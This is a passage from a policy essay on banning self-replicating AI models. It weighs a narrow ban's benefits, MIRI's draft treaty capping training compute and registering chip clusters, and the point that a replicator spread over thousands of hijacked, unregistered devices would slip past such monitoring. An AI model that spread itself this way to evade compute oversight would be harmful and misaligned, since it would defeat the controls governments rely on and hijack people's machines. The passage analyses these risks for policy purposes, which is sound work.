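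The assumption of 40 lawful projects favours the ban. Replicators have so little business use that the true number might be closer to eight. If four of those were exempt, the ban would prevent only 3 units of harm, and the break-even growth would fall to 25 per cent for controlled outlaws and 1.5 per cent for reckless ones. There is too little lawful activity for a narrow ban to achieve much by ending it. The ban is worthwhile only if it makes outlaws fewer or weaker, for instance by letting police act before a replicator spreads and by telling hosting companies what to refuse.

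### Monitoring computing power

Supporters of a ban respond to the worry about rogue states by proposing to make the ban international and check that countries comply. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published the most detailed version, a draft agreement, in November 2025. Under the agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computing power anyone may use to train a model, banning training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill.

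Countries would not have to trust one another, because the draft agreement would have them track AI chips, register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 processors, and let inspectors check what the larger clusters are doing. Advanced chips come from a small number of factories and large data centres use a great deal of electricity, so a government would find it hard to hide a big training run. MIRI admits that the political will for the agreement doesn't yet exist.

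The agreement would address the rogue-state objection fairly well for MIRI's purpose, because a country would need tens of thousands of chips to train a superintelligence, and inspectors or satellites could find where they are kept.

Running an existing model takes far less computing power than training one, and some models in the replication tests needed only a single processor or a set of television boxes. A replicator spread across thousands of hijacked machines might use more computing power in total than a registered cluster, but it would be unregistered, and each owner would see only one slow device. Lowering the registration threshold enough to catch these machines would mean monitoring gaming computers and household electronics, which few people would accept and no inspectorate could manage.

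Dubber and Lazar doubt that a treaty could control military hacking agents. Such tools are cheap and easy to deny, and a state can't show inspectors the software flaws it plans to use without making them worthless. Code also leaks in a way that nuclear material doesn't. They conclude that a prohibition would leave out the actors most willing to take risks, namely rogue states and cybercriminals, and could make defenders complacent. Complacency is a real risk, but governments could pay for better defences while a ban was in force. The Biological Weapons Convention faced a similar verification problem and still seems to have had some effect.

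MIRI's agreement could do more against replicators indirectly. If nobody could train models beyond a certain size, open-weight models would improve more slowly, and so would any replicator built from them. Kimi K2.5, which came close to GPT-5, took almost six times as much computing power to train as the draft would allow. MIRI recognises that better training methods would gradually produce more capable models with the permitted computing power. But the agreement could still keep a reckless person from downloading a much more capable model, without anyone having to find that person or their machine.
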